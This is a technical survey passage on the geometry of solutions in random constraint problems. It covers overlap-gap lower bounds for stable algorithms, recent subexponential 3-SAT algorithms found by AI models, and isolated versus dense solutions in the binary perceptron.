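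For the pure model with p = 3, f″(q) = 6q and the integral is 1.633, so this route also ends at the threshold. The route reaches the minimum if the model has full replica symmetry breaking with no gaps in its range of overlaps. In that case, the configurations close to the minimum form a tree that branches at every distance from the centre. Each branch point is the average position of the configurations beyond it. The algorithm follows one branch to the surface by taking steps at right angles to its current position. In the pure model with p ≥ 3, the deepest valleys are nearly orthogonal and the tree branches only at the centre, so the algorithm has no intermediate branch points to follow.

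Mixtures in which the p = 2 term has enough weight for gradient flow to reach E_alg have full replica symmetry breaking, so ordinary descent should also approach the minimum there. This fits an earlier finding recounted in *Spectral Gap Bounds for Langevin Dynamics in Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses* (2026). Andrea Crisanti and Luca Leuzzi found that the gap between the threshold and equilibrium free energies shrinks as the number of levels of symmetry breaking grows, and disappears when there are infinitely many.

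Montanari designed a corresponding algorithm for spins with two values, first for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model and then, with Ahmed El Alaoui and Mark Sellke, for mixed models. It uses approximate message passing, a form of the cavity equations for systems in which every variable interacts with every other. For the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, it gets within any chosen percentage of the minimum energy in a time that grows as N², like the number of couplings, with a constant factor that depends on the percentage. This guarantee requires that the overlaps have no gap, which physicists believe is true of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model but nobody has proved. Semidefinite programming, a standard method for such problems, reaches only about 83% of the optimum.

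## Proving that whole classes of algorithms fail

Measurements show where today's solvers stop finding solutions, but someone may invent a better solver. To rule out algorithms that nobody has written yet, mathematicians prove that no algorithm with a certain widely shared property can succeed. That property is usually stability, which means that a small change to the problem changes the output only slightly. A stable algorithm must fail if good solutions never lie at certain distances from one another.

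### The overlap gap property

A random problem has the overlap gap property if there are fixed numbers ν₁ < ν₂ such that, with probability tending to 1 as N grows, every pair of good solutions s and s′ satisfies

d(s, s′) ≤ ν₁ or d(s, s′) ≥ ν₂

Here d is the fraction of variables on which the two solutions differ, so their overlap is 1 − 2d. A good solution is a satisfying assignment in K-SAT, or a configuration with energy close enough to the minimum in an optimisation problem.

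For example, the pair counts for 8-SAT showed that at α = 170, no two solutions differ in between 6% and 27% of the variables, so ν₁ = 0.06 and ν₂ = 0.27.

Clustering is a weaker condition, because it describes only typical solutions, while the overlap gap applies to every pair, however rare.

### Why a stable algorithm cannot cross the gap

Suppose an algorithm solves random 8-SAT at α = 170. We can test its stability by changing the formula gradually.

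1. Draw a random formula and replace its clauses one at a time with new random clauses, until none of the originals remain. Every formula along the way is a random formula of the same density, and the last is independent of the first.
2. Run the algorithm on each formula with the same random seed, and measure how far each output is from the first one. This distance starts at zero.
3. At the end, the distance is at least 33%. The expected number of pairs that solve two independent formulas and differ in a fraction x of the variables is about exp{N [ln 2 + S(x) + 2α ln(1 − 2^(−8))]}, where S(x) is the entropy used in the earlier pair counts. The exponent is negative for x below 0.33.
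4. No output along the way can be between 6% and 27% from the first. This gap holds even when the two formulas share only some clauses, because replacing a shared clause by two independent ones makes pairs closer than 50% less likely.
5. The distance must therefore jump from below 6% to above 27% when a single clause changes.

An algorithm whose output changes in fewer than 21% of the variables at each step cannot make that jump, so it must fail on at least one of the formulas. Step 4 uses a stronger version of the property, the ensemble overlap gap property, which rules out the same distances between solutions of two correlated problems.

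With 170N replacements, the argument shows only that the algorithm fails with probability at least about 1/(170N). If the output is also stable when 1% of the clauses change at once, the path needs only 101 formulas, and the failure probability is at least 1/101 for every large N. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a constant failure probability is evidence of hardness, because fast algorithms for easy problems usually succeed almost every time.

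For problems with Gaussian coefficients G, Gong and colleagues define stability by mixing in a little fresh randomness G′:

G̃ = √(1 − η) G + √η G′

An algorithm is stable if, when run on G and G̃ with the same seed, its outputs are almost certainly within a chosen distance of each other. According to *Stable Algorithms Lower Bounds for Estimation* (2026), low-degree polynomials, low-depth circuits and local search with a bounded running time are often stable.

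A low-degree polynomial algorithm computes each output variable as a polynomial in the numbers that describe the problem. If the polynomial has degree D, each term depends on at most D of those numbers. If we redraw a fraction η of the numbers, a term stays unchanged with probability at least about 1 − Dη, so the output changes little as long as Dη is small.

### From pairs to many solutions

For large K, pairs of solutions have an overlap gap only above about half the satisfiability threshold. The best algorithm with a proven guarantee works only up to a clause density of roughly 2^K ln K/K, a fraction of the threshold that shrinks to zero as K grows. Large cliques in random graphs show why pairs give such a weak bound and how larger groups of solutions improve it.

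A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. In a random graph on n vertices, where each pair is joined with probability 1/2, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ n vertices, while a simple greedy search finds one with about log₂ n. *The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness* (2026) recounts that the overlap gap for pairs of cliques rules out stable algorithms only for finding cliques larger than (1 + 1/√2) log₂ n, or about 1.71 log₂ n.

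To see where this number comes from, write L = log₂ n and consider cliques of aL vertices. Their expected number is about

2^[(a − a²/2)L²]

Requiring a second clique that shares L vertices with the first multiplies the count by 2^[−(a−1)²L²/2]. At a = 1.5, the first clique adds 0.375 to the coefficient of L² in the exponent, and the second subtracts 0.125. The total is 0.25, which is positive, so the count does not rule out such pairs. Each further clique that shares L vertices with the earlier ones subtracts another 0.125. For five such cliques the total is −0.125, so almost no large graph contains them.

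For m cliques, the total becomes negative above a = 1 + 1/√m. The bound is 1.71 for pairs, 1.58 for triples and 1.1 for a hundred cliques. As m grows, it approaches 1, the size that greedy search reaches.

A stable algorithm would produce such a forbidden group. We start with its output on one graph, then gradually redraw the edges until the new output shares only about L vertices with the cliques found so far. We record that output and repeat. Each time, the overlap starts as the whole clique and eventually falls below L vertices. Because the algorithm is stable, the overlap shrinks gradually, so it has to pass through L.

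### Which algorithms fail on random K-SAT

David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan applied the many-solution argument to random NAE-K-SAT, in which the K literals of a clause must not all have the same value. They studied sequential local algorithms, which set one variable using only nearby clauses, simplify the formula and continue. For large K, they proved that these algorithms fail above a density of about

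(2^(K−1)/K) ln² K

Solutions exist up to about 2^(K−1) ln 2 clauses per variable. The class includes belief and survey propagation decimation if the number of message-passing rounds between assignments grows slowly enough with N. In practice, programs often iterate until the messages converge, which may take more rounds than the theorem covers.

Guy Bresler and Brice Huang obtained a sharper result for random K-SAT in 2021. For large K, low-degree polynomials fail to find solutions above a density of about

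4.911 × 2^K ln K / K

This density is within a factor of five of the density up to which Fix provably works. Their class includes Fix, local algorithms on the factor graph, and decimation with a limited number of rounds. They ruled out polynomials that succeed with probability very close to 1. Huang and Mark Sellke later proved that the success probability of polynomials of degree far below N tends to zero above the same density.

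At K = 100, Fix works up to about 7% of the satisfiability threshold, and the Bresler–Huang density is about 33% of it. It is not known what fast algorithms can do between these densities. For K ≤ 21, the Bresler–Huang density is above 2^K ln 2, where there are no solutions. The theorem therefore does not limit algorithms for 3-SAT or 4-SAT, where solvers get close to the satisfiability threshold.

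Evaluating a polynomial of degree D takes at most order N^D time, up to factors that depend on D, so researchers use the degree as a rough measure of running time. The low-degree conjecture states that low-degree polynomials do as well as any polynomial-time algorithm in suitably regular detection problems, where the task is to tell whether data contain a hidden signal. *Stable Algorithms Lower Bounds for Estimation* describes the conjecture as challenged but still widely believed for many standard problems. Finding a K-SAT solution is a search problem, so treating the failure of low-degree polynomials as evidence that the problem is hard extends the conjecture beyond its original scope.

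### Branching solutions in spin glasses

For spin glasses, Huang and Sellke proved a bound that exactly matches the energy reached by the best known algorithms. The bound applies to Lipschitz algorithms, whose output changes by at most a constant times the change in the couplings. These include gradient descent, Langevin dynamics and approximate message passing when they run for a time that does not grow with N. In mixed models where every p is even, no such algorithm reaches an energy below E_alg, the value calculated in the previous section.

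The proof uses a branching version of the overlap gap property. It runs a Lipschitz algorithm on many correlated problems arranged like the leaves of a tree, where problems on nearby branches share more of their randomness. The algorithm's outputs then form a tree as well. Huang and Sellke can adjust the correlations to make the outputs branch at every distance from the centre of the sphere.

A short calculation on the sphere shows why such a tree cannot go lower than E_alg. Suppose k branches leave a point of squared length qN by perpendicular steps, each of squared length δN. Because the slope points in a single direction, its average contribution over the k steps can lower the energy by at most 1/√k of what one step straight downhill would achieve, which is negligible for large k. Curvature lowers the energy by at most δN√f″(q) per step. The algorithm that starts at the centre achieves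 this same decrease, so the total is again E_alg. A single path could do better by following the slope, but a stable algorithm would have to do equally well on all the branches.

*Stable and Online Algorithms for Random Matrix Discrepancy* (2026) notes that related arguments now also apply to online algorithms, which receive the problem piece by piece and must commit to each decision before the next piece arrives.

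### Easy problems with an overlap gap

All these proofs concern stable algorithms, and some fast algorithms are unstable. The standard example is Gaussian elimination on random XORSAT. It finds a solution in time of order N³, even though the solution clusters are frozen and *The satisfiability threshold and solution space* (Gao and Morrison, 2025) proves that they lie far apart.

A chain of equations shows how elimination avoids the obstacle:

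x₁ = 0, x₁ ⊕ x₂ = 0, x₂ ⊕ x₃ = 0, …

The only solution sets every variable to 0. Changing the first equation to x₁ = 1 changes the only solution to all 1s. Any correct algorithm's output must change with it, so no correct algorithm is stable on the chain. *Contested Cluster Selectors* (2026) adds that elimination is a global, high-degree function of its input, so low-degree bounds do not apply to it either.

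The traditional reply is that XORSAT is an exception because its constraints are linear equations. K-SAT has no comparable structure. Even in XORSAT, if a small fraction of the equations are wrong, the system has no exact solution, and Gaussian elimination no longer helps find the assignment that violates the fewest equations.

This reply does not work for shortest paths. In *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, Li and Schramm (2024) proved that finding the shortest path between two vertices of a sparse random graph has an overlap gap, although standard algorithms solve it quickly. They proved the same for complete graphs with random edge lengths.

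To see where the gap comes from, suppose the graph has n vertices with an average of c neighbours. The expected number of paths with ℓ edges between two given vertices is about c^ℓ/n, so the shortest path has about log n/log c edges. Now replace a fraction y of the shortest path with a detour of the same length. The expected number of such detours between two given vertices is about n^(y−1), which is 0.001 for a million vertices and y = 1/2. Two nearly shortest paths therefore share either almost all their edges or almost none.

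A path also has more and more edges as n grows. Redrawing any fixed fraction of the graph's edges therefore almost certainly breaks the path when n is large enough, and its replacement may be completely different. Again, the correct answer itself is unstable, regardless of how long an algorithm takes to find it.

Li and Schramm showed that polynomials of degree O(log n), comparable to the number of edges in the path, can find shortest paths in sparse graphs. In K-SAT, the solution has N variables, and the strengthened theorem rules out polynomials of any degree far below N. A low-degree test would therefore have correctly classified shortest paths as easy, while the overlap gap alone suggested that they were hard, but both tests wrongly classify XORSAT as hard.

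*Ultrametric OGP* (2026) accepts that shortest paths disprove a general link between overlap gaps and hardness, but notes that the gaps may still matter for particular algorithms and problems. This is reasonable, because the theorems about stable algorithms remain true. For large K, the case that random K-SAT is hard above the Fix density rests on these theorems and the failure of every known algorithm, including unstable ones, but this doesn't prove that all polynomial-time algorithms fail.

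### Worst-case hardness is a separate question

A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on random inputs. Montanari's example is optimizing the energy function of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. For arbitrary couplings, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a fraction 1/(log N)^c of the best possible value, for some constant c > 0, unless P = NP. For random Gaussian couplings, his message-passing algorithm gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum if the overlaps have no gap.

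For K-SAT, the main assumption about worst-case running time was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that there is a constant δ > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(δN) on some formulas with N variables. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. For every fixed K, their algorithms decide satisfiability, and even count all the solutions, in time

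2^[O(N ln ln N/√ln N)]

The factor ln ln N disappears when the clause density is bounded, as in random formulas. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the company's model found the core algorithm without human input and that the result has a Lean proof. OpenAI's result also has a Lean proof, for a slightly weaker bound. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an elementary 18-page refutation of ETH a month later.

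### Counting solutions by bending the formula

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's algorithms, which counts solutions by changing the formula until it splits into independent parts. Hayes's formula without its third clause is small enough to show the idea:

(p OR not q) AND (q OR r)

The formula has four solutions. To count them, we give each clause the value 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 otherwise, multiply the two values, and add the products over all eight assignments. The two clauses share q, so we can't count their solutions separately.

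Now replace q in the second clause by (1 − T)q + Tr, where T is an adjustable number. At T = 0 this is the original formula. At T = 1 the second clause contains only r, so it shares no variables with the first. Three settings of p and q satisfy the first clause and one setting of r satisfies the second, so the sum is 3 × 1 = 3. For general T the sum is 4 − T. It has value 3 and slope −1 at T = 1, so extrapolating to T = 0 gives 4, the correct count.

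In a large formula, the sum is a polynomial of much higher degree in T. The algorithm evaluates the polynomial and some of its derivatives at a few values of T where the variables split into groups, then reconstructs its value at T = 0. The groups remain linked through a few summary quantities, such as the number of true variables in a group. The algorithm tries every combination of these quantities and every assignment within each group.

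The saving depends on the number of groups, which Dias and Lima give as roughly

√ln N/(ln ln N)²

The number of groups grows extremely slowly with the number of variables. Ignoring constants, it is only one half for 10^80 variables, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. With only one group, trying every assignment within it is an exhaustive search over the whole K-SAT formula.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that this algorithm is an exhaustive search below 2^(10^10) variables. OpenAI's second algorithm, which achieves the better bound by combining tables of numbers along a network, is an exhaustive search below 2^131071 variables and clauses, and it still has large overheads once it stops searching exhaustively. Dias and Lima found that, for random 3-SAT at the satisfiability threshold, the proved running time stays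 above 2^N unless N has more than 500 billion binary digits.

In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) lowered the size above which the algorithm is faster than earlier ones. At a density of 4.26, this crossover fell from about 2^552040 clauses to 2^10766, which is still far beyond any practical size. Majdoddin also proved that, judging by the leading term of running time, a class of similar constructions cannot be faster than the best earlier algorithms on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, so better constants alone will not make these methods practical.

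### What the refutation changes for random formulas

The new algorithms work on every formula, including random ones. For large enough N, they can decide in subexponential time whether a random 3-SAT formula near the threshold is satisfiable, and they prove unsatisfiability faster than Davis–Putnam solvers. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that resolution, the form of reasoning those solvers use, requires exponentially long proofs for random unsatisfiable formulas of fixed density. That theorem still holds, but it does not apply to algorithms that count using polynomials or tables.

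Exact counting also allows uniform sampling in subexponential time, even when the solutions form clusters. The sampler sets the variables one at a time, making each true with probability equal to the fraction of the remaining solutions in which it is true. It never moves from one solution to another, so clusters do not obstruct it.

The new algorithms save far too little time to make random K-SAT easy. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the running-time bound for a million variables at fixed density would be about 2^269000 instead of 2^1000000. The refutation gives no polynomial-time algorithm above the Fix density, and the theorems about stable and low-degree algorithms do not rely on the hypothesis. The refutation is also consistent with using polynomial degree as a guide to running time, because that rule of thumb ignores logarithmic factors in the exponent and the new algorithms save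 less than one such factor.

A slightly weaker worst-case hypothesis remains plausible. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose using the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. They show that it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(N^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new exponent, N ln ln N/√ln N, eventually exceeds N^(1−ε) for every such ε, so it does not refute this hypothesis. For random 3-SAT above a density of 3, Dias and Lima proved that the version of OpenAI's method that works directly with clauses needs time at least 2^(c√N) for some constant c > 0. Their bound does not cover the other versions of OpenAI's method or Anthropic's algorithm.

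## The binary perceptron: isolated solutions and rare dense regions

In random K-SAT, typical solutions cluster and freeze only above certain densities. In the binary perceptron, a single artificial neuron whose weights can only be +1 or −1, almost every solution is isolated at every density. Simple training algorithms still find solutions. In 2015, physicists proposed that these algorithms find rare solutions with exponentially many others nearby, and mathematicians have since proved parts of this account.

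### Training a neuron as a constraint satisfaction problem

A perceptron receives N numbers ξ₁, …, ξ_N, multiplies each by a weight Wᵢ, and outputs the sign of the sum. A training set consists of αN random input patterns, each with a desired output of +1 or −1. If we multiply each pattern by its desired output, every requirement takes the same form:

Σᵢ Wᵢ ξᵢ > 0

Each training example is a constraint on the weights, and the energy is the number of examples the perceptron misclassifies. Every constraint involves all N weights, whereas a K-SAT clause involves only K variables.

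For example, take three weights and the patterns (+1, +1, −1) and (+1, −1, +1). Of the eight possible weight vectors, only (+1, +1, +1) and (+1, −1, −1) satisfy both constraints. They differ in two weights, and changing any single weight in either one breaks a constraint.

Physicists study two versions of the problem. In the storage setting, the desired outputs are random, so the perceptron has nothing to learn except the examples themselves. In the teacher–student setting, another binary perceptron, the teacher, supplies the outputs, and the student tries to recover the teacher's rule. A student whose weights have overlap q with the teacher's misclassifies a new random pattern with probability

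(1/π) arccos q

which is 14% at an overlap of 0.9.

### Capacity

In the storage setting, each random pattern rules out half of the weight vectors, so the expected number of solutions is 2^((1−α)N). The capacity, the largest density at which solutions exist, is therefore at most 1. In 1989, Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard used the replica method to predict a capacity of about 0.833. With real-valued weights, the capacity is 2, and the problem is much easier because the set of solutions is convex.

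As in K-SAT, rare samples with unusually many solutions inflate the expected number. In these samples, the patterns all tilt slightly towards a common direction. At α = 0.8, this makes their vector sum about 23% longer than usual.

In *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018), Ding and Sun used a message-passing algorithm to estimate the centre of the solution set, then applied the second-moment method only to weight vectors suitably placed around that centre. This proved that solutions exist below the predicted capacity. In *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024), Brice Huang proved the matching upper bound. Both proofs assumed conditions, not yet fully verified, on the signs of explicit functions.

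Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified the conditions with interval arithmetic, in which the computer keeps guaranteed bounds on every number. Huang's condition concerned an infinite plane, so Shmalo changed coordinates to map the plane to a bounded region that a computer could check piece by piece. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600 for both Gaussian and ±1 inputs.

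In the teacher–student setting, the teacher is always a solution. According to the replica method, exponentially many others exist up to α ≈ 1.245, and above that density the teacher is the only solution.

### Why typical solutions are isolated

Flipping a single weight of the teacher shows where the isolation comes from. Suppose a perceptron has a million weights and half a million examples with Gaussian inputs. The sums Σᵢ Wᵢ ξᵢ are typically around 1,000 in size, and flipping one weight changes each by about 2. On average, about 318 of the sums are close enough to zero to change sign. The flipped vector is a solution only if none of them do, which has a probability of about e^(−318).

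If we flip a fraction d of the weights, the expected number of solutions at that distance is about

exp{N [S(d) + α ln(1 − θ/π)]}, with θ = arccos(1 − 2d)

where S(d), the same entropy as in the pair counts for K-SAT, counts the ways to choose the flips. For small d, the second term is about −(2α/π)√d. This outweighs S(d), however small α is, because √d shrinks more slowly than d ln(1/d). At α = 0.5, the exponent is negative up to d ≈ 0.2%, so the nearest other solution is about 2,000 flips away. In K-SAT, flipping a variable affects only the few clauses that contain it, which is why solutions at low density have close neighbours.

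Above α ≈ 1.45, the exponent in the same formula is negative at every distance, so the teacher is the only solution. The replica value of 1.245 is lower because it describes typical samples rather than the average.

Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, used the replica method to calculate how many solutions lie at each distance from a typical solution in the storage setting. At any positive density α, they found no other solutions within a distance proportional to N, and this empty region grew with α. Physicists call this structure frozen one-step replica symmetry breaking. Each typical cluster has zero internal entropy, so the complexity accounts for the entire entropy of the solutions. They concluded that this isolation explains why local search slows down, and that reaching any fixed density takes time exponential in N.

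*Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* proved in 2026 that nearly all solutions are isolated. For every α > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, in almost every large sample, all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within δN flips, where c > 0 depends on α.

In the storage setting, the fraction of solutions with a close neighbour is difficult to analyse because its denominator is the total number of solutions, Z, which fluctuates in ways that are hard to control. The proof therefore draws a Poisson number of patterns instead of a fixed number, which makes the numbers of different kinds of constraint independent. Suppose W is a solution. Each further constraint can remove a neighbour W′ but never decreases 1/Z. The indicator that W′ is a solution and 1/Z therefore respond in opposite directions to added constraints, so the average of their product is at most the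 product of their averages. This eliminates Z and leaves a count much like the one for the teacher. GPT-6 suggested the Poisson step.

### Weighting solutions by their neighbours

Huang and Kabashima's conclusion about running time did not match the performance of existing algorithms. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four heuristics that solve large storage problems in nearly linear time, up to densities between 0.69 and 0.75. Two of these store only a few discrete values and update each weight using local information.

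The solutions these heuristics find are not typical. Baldassi and colleagues started random walks from such solutions in perceptrons with 1,001 weights at α = 0.4, flipping one weight at a time and visiting only other solutions. The walks reached distances proportional to N. A separate estimate with 10,001 weights gave exponentially many solutions near the starting solution, where the theory of typical solutions predicts none.

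To describe such solutions, Baldassi and colleagues changed how much each solution counts. Let 𝒩(W, d) be the number of solutions that differ from W in a fraction d of the weights. They studied the sum

Σ 𝒩(W, d)^y, over all solutions W

At y = 0 every solution counts equally, and as y increases, solutions with many neighbours count for more. Suppose there are e^(0.5N) solutions with e^(0.01N) neighbours each, and e^(0.2N) solutions with e^(0.05N) neighbours each. The two groups contribute e^((0.5+0.01y)N) and e^((0.2+0.05y)N) to the total weight. The smaller group dominates for y > 7.5, even though it contains an exponentially small share of the solutions.

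The local entropy is the average of (1/N) ln 𝒩(W, d) over the solutions W selected in this way. To find the densest regions, Baldassi and colleagues increased y until the calculation gave only a subexponential number of selected solutions. At larger y, their entropy would be negative, which is impossible for binary weights.

At every constraint density α below capacity, the local entropy at small distances d was positive and close to S(d), its value when every weight vector is a solution. The cores of the rare regions are therefore almost as dense with solutions as possible, although the regions shrink as α increases and vanish at capacity.

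Later work recounted by Zecchina and Perrupato traces the dense regions to solutions with a high margin, meaning that every sum Σᵢ Wᵢ ξᵢ is at least κ√N for some κ > 0. Flipping 0.1% of the weights at random typically changes each sum by about 0.063√N. If κ = 0.5, breaking even the tightest constraint takes a change about eight times larger, which has a probability of about 10^(−15). With a million weights, nearly every vector at that distance is therefore also a solution. High-margin solutions are rarer than typical ones but closer together, and solutions with progressively lower margins surround them.

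An isolated solution, by contrast, must have almost no margin. Gong and colleagues point out that at least one of its sums must be less than twice the largest input, since otherwise flipping a single weight would break no constraint.

Isolated typical solutions and rare dense regions also occur when weights can take more than two values. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) found both for weights with several levels and fixed signs, which are closer to biological synapses.

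### Where the dense regions break up

In the storage setting, the local entropy increases steadily with distance for α up to about 0.77. Just above this density, it falls over a range of distances, and at α = 0.79 the curve has a gap. Baldassi and colleagues suggested that the dense cores belong to one huge connected structure below 0.77, which breaks into separate, hard-to-find pieces above it. In the teacher–student setting, the same change occurs at α ≈ 1.1.

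The measured limits of the heuristics fit this suggestion fairly well. In the storage problem, the heuristics stop working at densities between 0.69 and 0.75, just below 0.77. With a teacher, they work well except at densities between about 1 and 1.5, so they start to fail slightly before the predicted breakup. However, 0.77 is the density at which the replica-symmetric calculation becomes inconsistent, and the link to a broken structure is a conjecture. A simplified model with more levels of symmetry breaking gave nearly the same curves, which makes 0.77 more credible but does not establish the link.

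Baldassi and colleagues also used local entropy to search for solutions. Their entropy-driven Monte Carlo method changes a few weights at a time and accepts or rejects each change according to an estimate of how many solutions lie nearby. It solved the storage problem up to at least α ≈ 0.65 in almost linear time, while the running time of simulated annealing grew exponentially. It also solved 4-SAT formulas on which annealing failed.

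Proved guarantees are much lower. The best is in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (Jo and Lee, 2026). The algorithm is online, meaning it sets the weights one by one and has access only to the inputs that multiply the current and earlier weights.

Majority voting, the simplest online rule, gives each weight the sign that makes its total contribution over all the patterns positive. Each pattern's weighted sum, divided by √N, then has mean √(2/(πα)) and standard deviation 1. At α = 0.3 the mean is 1.46, and about 7% of the sums are still negative. Each choice of sign can raise the sums by only a limited amount on average, so a better algorithm directs more of this increase to the patterns whose sums are lagging. Jo and Lee found the best way to divide this increase by solving a control problem for a single random walk, and they reserved the last weights for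 correcting any remaining shortfalls.

They proved that an online algorithm can succeed below a certain density, the online threshold, and that none can above it. The threshold lies between 0.327 and 0.367 when the required margin κ is zero. When κ is large, the online threshold and the capacity are both close to 2/(πκ²), the density at which majority voting alone gives the sums an average of κ√N. Algorithms can therefore reach almost the full capacity when κ is large.

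| Storage density α | What happens there | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Limit for Kim and Roche's repeated majority voting | proof |
| 0.1 | Limit for Li, Schramm and Zhou's algorithm | proof |
| 0.327 | Jo and Lee's online algorithm works at least this far | proof |
| 0.65 | Entropy-driven Monte Carlo works at least this far | measurement |
| 0.69 to 0.75 | The best heuristics stop | measurement |
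| 0.77 | The densest regions may break up | replica calculation |
| 0.833 | The last solutions disappear | proof |

*Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) characterises exactly what Lipschitz algorithms can achieve when minimising a broad class of perceptron energies. Researchers expect the matching message-passing algorithm to exceed 0.327, but nobody has yet calculated its limit.

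### The symmetric perceptron

Much more is known about a variant in which each sum must lie between two limits:

−κ√N ≤ Σᵢ Wᵢ ξᵢ ≤ κ√N

−W is a solution whenever W is, so the solution set is always centred at zero. This removes the effect that inflated the average in the original model, and the expected number of solutions gives the exact capacity. The capacity is ln 2/ln(1/p), where p is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies between −κ and κ. For κ = 1, it is 1.816. At κ ≈ 0.674, each pattern rules out half of all weight vectors, as in the original model, but the capacity is 1, compared with 0.833 in the original.

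*Distribution of the threshold for the symmetric perceptron* (Sah and Sawhney, 2023) also showed that the number of random patterns at which the last solution disappears varies by only a constant amount, however large N is. In 3-SAT, the corresponding number of clauses varies by at least about √N.

Counting pairs for κ = 1 shows how isolated typical solutions can coexist with rare groups. Let p₂ be the probability that two weight vectors a distance d apart both satisfy a random constraint. Each solution has an expected exp{N [S(d) + α ln(p₂/p)]} others at that distance, and multiplying by the expected number of solutions gives the number of pairs. For d = 1%, the values are:

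| α | Solutions | Neighbours per solution | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e^(0.311N) | e^(−0.002N) | e^(0.309N) |
| 1.75 | e^(0.025N) | e^(−0.046N) | e^(−0.021N) |

At α = 1, a typical solution has no neighbour at this distance, but there are so many solutions that an exponentially small share of them can still have one. At α = 1.75, the expected number of pairs also vanishes, both at this distance and at every other distance from 0.2% to 7%. This overlap gap begins just below capacity. In *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (2022), Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues used larger groups of solutions to obtain stronger barriers.

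In 2021, Will Perkins and Changji Xu, and separately Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly, proved that typical solutions of the symmetric model are isolated at every density below capacity. Abbe, Li and Sly then proved that a rare cluster, containing an exponentially small share of all solutions, exists at low densities. Any solution in the cluster can be reached from any other by flipping one weight at a time without leaving the cluster, and the two solutions furthest apart differ in almost as many weights as possible. A version of repeated majority voting finds solutions in this cluster. Abbe, Li and Sly also proved that such a cluster exists in the original model with inputs of ±1, and the strong freezing theorem implies that it is rare there too.

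Some kinds of algorithm can therefore find a solution at densities where they cannot sample solutions uniformly. Ahmed El Alaoui and David Gamarnik proved that stable algorithms cannot sample the symmetric model's solutions uniformly, even approximately, at any positive density.

### Can an algorithm find an isolated solution?

Two theorems from 2026 show that large classes of algorithms cannot find the isolated solutions and therefore need the rare cluster. The cluster's existence alone did not establish this, because algorithms might also have found some of the isolated solutions.

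Gong and colleagues proved that a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. Overlap gaps are hard to establish for isolated solutions, so they instead supposed that a stable algorithm finds such a solution with probability s, and then redrew a tiny part of the inputs.

1. The output barely moves, so with probability about s a small ball around the old output contains exactly one solution of the new problem.
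2. One can divide the ball into two parts so that the probabilities of finding a solution in each part have a product of at least 2s²/9.
3. Vectors in the ball are so similar that if one of them satisfies the new constraints, the others become more likely to do so. Both parts therefore contain a solution with probability at least 2s²/9.
4. This can happen only when the ball does not contain exactly one solution, so 2s²/9 ≤ 1 − s, which gives s ≤ 0.842.

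If a stable algorithm solves the problem almost every time, the probability that its output is isolated tends to zero. This result applies to Kim and Roche's algorithm, but it is not clear whether Jo and Lee's algorithm is stable in the required sense.

Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, proved that any online algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability tending to zero, at every density, in both the original and the symmetric model. Once an online algorithm has set all but the last few weights, at most one way of setting the rest can lead to an isolated solution. The algorithm must then choose each remaining sign correctly without seeing the inputs still to come, which almost never works, even with unlimited computing time.

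Together with strong freezing, these theorems confirm that successful algorithms of both kinds return atypical solutions. They do not show that the solutions lie in large dense regions, since a solution with even one neighbour is not isolated. Li and Schoenbach's theorem also applies when isolation means only that there is no other solution within about (ln N)⁵ flips, which is close to the smallest possible scale.

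### Training that looks for flat regions

The weighted sum of Baldassi and colleagues leads directly to a training method. When y is a whole number, 𝒩(W, d)^y counts the ways to choose y solutions at distance d from W, so we can look for a dense region by training several copies of a network at once and pulling them towards a common centre. A narrow valley has little room for copies that are still some distance apart, so the pull favours regions where many good weight settings lie close together. Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues developed replicated stochastic gradient descent from this idea in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) and tested it on committee machines (small two-layer networks) with binary weights.

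Entropy-SGD, which Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues introduced in 2016 for networks with real-valued weights, needs only one copy. It replaces the training loss L(w) with a smoothed version:

L̃(w) = −ln ∫ exp[−L(w′) − γ|w − w′|²/2] dw′

The gradient of L̃ is γ times the difference between w and the average of w′ under the weighting in the integral. The algorithm estimates this average by taking noisy gradient steps around the current weights, then moves w towards it. For a single weight at a minimum with loss L₀ and curvature a, L̃ equals L₀ + ½ ln(a + γ) plus a constant. If γ = 1, a minimum with curvature 3 has a lower smoothed loss than one with curvature 99, even if the flatter minimum's ordinary loss is 1.6 higher.

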